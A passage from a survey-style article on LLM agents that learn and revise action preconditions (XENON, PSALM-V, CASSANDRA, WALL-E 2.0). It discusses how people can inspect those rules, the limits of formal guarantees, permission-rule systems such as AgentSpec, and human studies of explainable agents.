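| None | XENON | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |
| None | None | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

The LLM's corrections to commands raised the result from 84% to 93% in the standard game but made no difference when the commands were unfamiliar. With altered requirements, self-correction raised the result from 13% to 30%, still far below XENON's 97%. The LLM seems to have kept relying on what it had learned about the standard game.

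These results are for an LLM with only seven billion parameters, and a stronger model may correct itself better. XENON's advantage is that its procedure works even with a weak model.

XENON's main weakness is that it must eventually obtain an item to learn the item's true requirements. In MineRL, it completed 79% of long tasks when given the correct requirements and 54% when it had to learn them. For redstone items, completion fell from 75% to zero. The controller couldn't gather the large quantities that XENON calls for after repeated failures, so the agent never obtained a redstone item to learn from. With the better controller in Mineflayer, XENON learned the requirements of five of the six redstone items.

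### Letting old evidence expire

After an environment changes, old evidence can be worse than none. A system could give each rule an expiry date, after which the rule has to pass the test again on new data. PSALM-V uses a more gradual method. It assigns each possible precondition a belief between 0 and 1, which usually starts at 1 when an LLM first proposes it. In every later round, the LLM proposes a new set of preconditions, and the belief p changes to

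0.8p + 0.2a − 0.14b.

Here a is 1 if the LLM proposes the same precondition again, b is 1 if it proposes the opposite, and each is otherwise 0. The belief presumably can't fall below 0. (The published formula takes the minimum of this value and 0, which would keep every belief at or below zero, so it was probably meant to take the maximum.)

If the LLM stops proposing a precondition, the belief falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and reaches 0.11 after ten rounds. If the LLM proposes the opposite every time, the belief reaches zero after four rounds. The system uses the beliefs as probabilities when it decides which preconditions to include in the next plan, so a fading belief also lets the agent try actions that the precondition had blocked. With a belief of 0.51, for example, the system would leave out a precondition about light almost half the time, and the agent might then try gathering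 at night.

However, the beliefs reflect what the LLM has recently proposed, not how often an action has succeeded. If the LLM repeats the same mistake in every round, the belief in it stays at 1. The belief in a correct precondition can also fall if the LLM stops mentioning it, perhaps because it concerns a rare situation.

In ALFRED, where the agent saw only part of its surroundings, PSALM-V completed 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet planning without learned preconditions. Zhu and colleagues also tested PSALM-V on a real robot arm that stacks blocks and sometimes fails to carry out a valid action. In all three robot tasks, it recovered the correct preconditions and effects after nine or ten actions. PSALM-V can therefore tolerate some random failures, but these experiments didn't isolate the effect of forgetting or include an environment that changes during learning.

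### Revising rules after surprises

A system can also revise a rule whenever an outcome contradicts its prediction. CASSANDRA considers a precondition too strict if it rejects an action that succeeded, and too permissive if it accepts one that failed. For each error, an LLM suggests several code changes, each to a single function. CASSANDRA keeps the best change only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of transitions.

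This second test protects against overreacting to one unusual result. After a single lucky night, the LLM might suggest deleting the light rule. If the separate transitions include several failed nights, deleting the rule would make predictions on those transitions worse, so CASSANDRA would keep it, whereas WALL-E would discard it.

In the theme park, these revisions raised CASSANDRA's accuracy in predicting whether an action was valid from 85.9% to 94.5%. The adapted WALL-E reached 87.8%, and an adapted WorldCoder 90.5%.

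An agent that obeys its own rules never tries the actions they forbid, so it can't find out that one would have succeeded. Revising rules after unexpected outcomes can correct a rule that is too permissive as the agent works. To correct a rule that is too strict, the system also needs deliberate trials or records from an agent that was free to ignore the rule.

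## What readable rules let a person inspect

A person can sometimes correct an overly strict rule without running new trials. Someone who has played Minecraft could read WALL-E's rule about gathering in low light, see that it is too broad, and delete it. This is the main argument for writing rules in plain language. When a check rejects an action, a person can find the rule responsible and the condition the agent failed to meet, then edit the rule and predict what the edit should do.

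A neural policy has no comparable rules to read. DreamerV3 outscored WALL-E 2.0 in most of the altered Mars worlds, but none of its network weights stands for "iron needs a stone pickaxe". To change how the policy handles that one requirement, a developer would normally have to retrain the network and then test whether anything else had changed. An LLM can explain its choice in words, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice.

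The rule sets are also short. The lists that Zhou and colleagues publish for WALL-E 2.0 contain nine rules for Mars and 12 for ALFWorld, so a person can read either in a few minutes. How much they learn from it depends on four questions:

- Does the code do what the text says?
- Does the recorded state match the world?
- Does changing the rule change the agent's behaviour as expected?
- How much of the behaviour do the rules explain, given that an opaque LLM still proposes every action?

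The Mars rule about iron is a good test case. According to its text, mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe "or better", and its code checks the inventory for a stone, iron or diamond pickaxe.

### Does the code do what the text says?

A person can check every case of the iron rule's code against its text, because the verdict on mining iron depends only on which of three names appear in the inventory. That gives 2³ = 8 cases. The code rejects the action when none of the names appears and accepts it in the other seven cases, as the text requires.

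Some knowledge of the game makes two details easier to notice. The LLM evidently interpreted "or better" using Minecraft, which has a diamond pickaxe. Crafter, the game behind Mars, has none, so the mistake is harmless. The code checks only that an item's name appears in the inventory, while the code for one of the placing rules also checks that the quantity is above zero. If the game listed missing items with a quantity of zero, the iron check would approve an agent with no pickaxe. This is probably not a problem in Mars, because the sample inventory lists only items the agent has.

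Other rules do worse on this question. In Minecraft, the code that checks fighting actions blocks bare-handed attacks, even though the game allows them. In Mars, the code for mining stone queries an LLM about which items are better than a wooden pickaxe, so a person would have to predict the LLM's answers as well as read the code. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) recommend storing every model answer with its date, prompt and inputs, as their own systems do. A person could then trace a wrongly blocked action to a particular answer, but still couldn't predict the next one.

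### Does the recorded state match the world?

The iron check reads the inventory, which should be accurate because Mars supplies it directly. But if the state has no inventory field, the code treats the inventory as empty and blocks the action. The agent would then receive a message advising it to get a pickaxe it may already have, and a person who read only that message would look for the fault in the wrong place.

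The risk is greater when software has to build the state from images. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that generates commands with the preconditions built in, so the language model does not have to infer them at each step. The researchers traced each failed task in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulator, to its earliest cause. For this agent, the remaining failures came from errors in the recorded state rather than invalid plans. In a typical case, a fork blended into the tabletop and the vision system detected it only at close range, so the state did not include it.

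Reading the rules would not reveal such an error, because the rules can all be correct. To find it, a person also needs to see the recorded state and compare it with an independent view of the scene.

### Does an edit have the expected effect?

If a person deletes the iron rule, the agent should sometimes try to mine iron with a wooden pickaxe again. The rule survived pruning, so it must have corrected at least one case in which the LLM wrongly expected success. In other cases the LLM may predict the failure without the rule, so deleting it changes nothing. WALL-E 2.0 also learns after every step, so it could relearn the rule after the next failed attempt.

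Making a rule more permissive can have no effect. Suppose a wooden pickaxe is enough to mine iron in one altered Mars world, and a person adds "wood_pickaxe" to the list in the code. The rule now accepts the action, but a failure rule cannot overturn the world model's own prediction of failure. An LLM may keep predicting failure based on the standard game, and the agent would then still have to revise its plan. Making a rule stricter works more reliably because the code can turn a predicted success into a rejection.

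Editing a rule may also have no effect if another rule overlaps with it. Two of the Mars rules reject making a tool when there is no table nearby, so deleting the simpler one changes no verdicts. Editing only a rule's sentence doesn't change the check either, because WALL-E 2.0 runs the code translated from it. An LLM would have to translate the sentence into code again, and the new translation could differ from the old one in other ways.

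A person can therefore predict an edited function's return value much more reliably than the agent's behaviour. Apparently, no one has published an experiment measuring how editing a learned failure rule changes that behaviour.

Handschuh and colleagues report correcting a related system, which handled simulated calls to a medical advice line. Rules decided what to ask, and a language model judged whether the caller had answered. At first the system reached the right decision in 243 of 280 runs, compared with 274 for a language model working alone. The recorded verdicts and reasons made it easy to trace the errors to a single cause in the judging step, which the developers corrected in one place. The system was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. The correction made it only about as accurate as the model alone.

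### How much of the behaviour do the rules explain?

The iron rule explains only why an attempt to mine iron without a good enough pickaxe is rejected. It doesn't explain why the agent tried to mine iron, or why it might turn to mining stone after the rejection instead of looking for food. The LLM makes those choices, and a person can read the message it received but can't see why it responded as it did.

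The rules in WALL-E 2.0 do not explain every rejection, because the agent must also revise its proposal when the world model predicts failure and no rule is active. Wen and colleagues' agent has no world model, so a person can trace each of its rejected actions to a verifier.

OntoAct's learned requirements explain why the software stopped 70 of the agent's 245 first proposals in Mars, but not why the LLM made any of the 245. Someone who knows the rules can predict some actions the agent will not take, but to predict what it will do, they also need to know how the LLM chooses among the actions the rules allow.

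Learned rules are much less informative than a policy written entirely as readable code, such as the complete game players that AutoHarness produced. In those players, the code chooses every move, so a patient reader could work out any move from it.

### What a formal guarantee can cover

Zhou and colleagues claim more than readability for their learned rules. WALL-E 2.0 states that compiling the learned knowledge into code makes planning "verifiable with formal guarantees", and the first WALL-E paper credits rules with "rigorous guarantees". Neither paper states a theorem that defines what these guarantees cover.

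The eight cases above prove that the iron code rejects every attempt to mine iron when the inventory lists none of the three pickaxes. WALL-E 2.0 can still execute a rejected action, because it executes its latest proposal once it reaches the revision limit. Stopping at the limit instead could guarantee that it never executes an action that a rule rejects. Even then, the rules could reject an action that would have succeeded or accept one that fails.

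The environment determines whether a rule is true. As in Stern and Juba's method, a successful action can rule out a supposed precondition but cannot confirm one.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about AI systems that explain their plans, describes a method for finding the cause of a single failure. The method lists every condition that was false when the action failed, then removes those that were also false when the action succeeded. Suppose an agent fails to mine iron when it has no stone pickaxe, no sapling and no table nearby, then succeeds with a stone pickaxe but still no sapling or table. This leaves only the pickaxe, which must be a precondition if the original list was complete. If the list omitted the real cause, the method can wrongly identify the pickaxe.

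Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, estimate how likely it is that a remaining condition is a real precondition. Assuming independent observations and no errors in recognising the condition, their reasoning gives

P = p / [p + (1 − p)qⁿ].

Here p is the probability before any evidence, q is how often the condition is true in general, and n is the number of successes, all of which occurred with the condition true. With p = 0.5 and a condition that is true half the time, five successes raise the probability to 97%. If the condition is true 95% of the time, five successes raise it only to 56%, and reaching 95% takes 58.

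In one test by Sreedharan and colleagues, on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the estimate for the correct precondition was only about 51% because the condition was so common. The iron rule could have the same problem. If a Mars agent almost always owns a stone pickaxe by the time it finds iron, its successes are weak evidence that it needed one.

Researchers can prove more about learned descriptions if they make strong assumptions. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, learn the preconditions and effects of an agent's abilities by testing in a simulator whether the agent can get from one situation to another. They prove that the descriptions fit all the recorded behaviour and that the agent has the abilities described.

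The proofs assume that the environment is deterministic, unchanging and fully observable, and that the vocabulary can express the true conditions. They also assume that the agent can move freely between any situations that the vocabulary does not distinguish. Zhou and colleagues designed WALL-E 2.0 for partly observable environments, so these proofs would not apply to it even if it learned in the same way. Only tests on new experience can show whether its rules are true.

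### Feasible actions that do harm

An accurate rule with bug-free code still does not make an agent safe, because a harmful action passes a precondition check if it would succeed. The check can even help the agent do harm. For example, if an agent tries to send money to the wrong person from an account with too little in it, a good suggestion for meeting the precondition would be to move funds from savings first, which would let the payment go through.

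*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means their son but may know other people called Bob. A transfer to the wrong Bob would succeed, like the overpriced purchase in WebShop, so no learned failure rule would block it.

AgentSpec is a language in which people write rules about what an agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the LLM reconsider.

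In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by household agents, and it kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. For household agents, 95.56% of what these rules flagged was hazardous, and they caught 70.96% of the hazards. In driving, the o1 rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A newer model might write better rules, but a person would still have to decide which actions are acceptable.

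Handschuh and colleagues call this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action, and the rules admit it, reject it with a reason, or narrow what the model may propose. WALL-E 2.0 broadly fits this description, but the catalogue's example is much stricter. In that example, an agent has to tell an applicant, Nora, which documents a master's programme requires. The model can propose looking up the requirements, sending Nora an admission offer, or finishing with an answer. The task permits only the lookup and the answer, so the rules reject the offer even though sending it might well succeed.

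The default is therefore the opposite of WALL-E's, which allows anything that no rule forbids. The agent in the example cannot complete its task without recorded evidence that it looked up the requirements, and it stops after four steps instead of executing a rejected action.

Handschuh and colleagues note that the pattern limits what can happen but does not show that an allowed action is the best one. They also warn that a reply can be "plausible but wrong" in a way that no check on the reply itself can detect. Their only evidence for the pattern is one demonstration run, so its practical benefit is unmeasured.

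The four questions also apply to permission rules. A rule that requires confirmation for transfers outside the family can have faulty code or rely on an outdated contact list. But the requirement itself is a person's choice. Experience can show that this choice is inconvenient or too lax, but not that it is false, as it can with a precondition.

### Studies with people

No published study appears to have tested whether people can use learned failure rules to predict, debug or correct an LLM agent. The closest evidence, from studies of other readable descriptions, is mixed.

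Sreedharan and colleagues tested explanations of failed actions. Their system learned which precondition was missing by sampling situations from a game, without using an LLM. In a comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 19 of 20 people found an explanation more useful when it named the missing precondition than when it gave only the failed action and where it happened.

In a second experiment, people played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing. Whenever a player broke a precondition, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group read the missing precondition in words. The other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI system would focus on. The highlighted area included the switch.

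| Explanation | Players | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, so a short statement of a missing precondition can help people. But the experiment measured how well participants understood the game, not how well they understood an agent. The participants were all graduate students, and the precondition they read was correct.

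Verma and colleagues came closer to testing prediction. They recruited 108 people online and analysed answers from 84. Everyone learned the rules of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. One group then read descriptions of the agent's keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned abilities, such as defeating a monster when next to it. For five pairs of pictures, each person chose the sequence that would take the agent from the first situation to the second. The group that read about abilities was faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. However, high-level abilities are easier to follow than keystrokes, so the benefit may not come from the preconditions.

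*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative study on correcting an agent. Fifty people played a cooperative cooking game with an AI partner, four rounds in each of two kitchens. For four of the five groups, the partner followed a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The first group could edit the tree between rounds, and the second could only look at it. The third group's partner retrained itself between rounds, and the group then saw the new tree. The fourth group never saw the tree. The fifth group's partner was a neural network.

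People who could see the tree did not score measurably better than people who played with the same partner without seeing it. In the larger kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only read it. Editing brought no significant improvement in the smaller kitchen, where players had to pass items over a barrier. The neural network had the best scores overall, although its lead over the editing group in the larger kitchen was not significant.

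The network was also stronger to begin with. In simulated games before the study, it averaged 403 points in the smaller kitchen and 295 in the larger one, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree. The study therefore shows only that people's edits did not fully make up for the tree's weaker starting policy, not that readability makes an agent worse. With just ten people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

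The trees had only two or three possible endings, so their size probably does not explain why reading them did not help. In the larger kitchen, people who knew decision trees well improved more than others. Usability scores for the editing tool also varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. A plain-language failure rule may be easier to read than a tree, but editing WALL-E's code would require some programming knowledge.

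People have also improved policies written as programs. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) describes a system that writes programs for Karel, a simple simulated robot. In one experiment, people without special expertise improved the robot's performance by editing those programs. The program determines everything Karel does, as the decision tree does for the cooking partner. Editing a failure rule gives a person less control over behaviour, because the LLM still chooses which actions to propose.

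These experiments also do not test whether people trust a false rule because it sounds sensible. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce what the user already believes. For example, someone who knows that Minecraft is dangerous at night might accept WALL-E's light rule without asking whether gathering in the dark is impossible. A direct test would give people learned rules, including some that are false and some whose code does not match their text, and measure how many of these faults they find.
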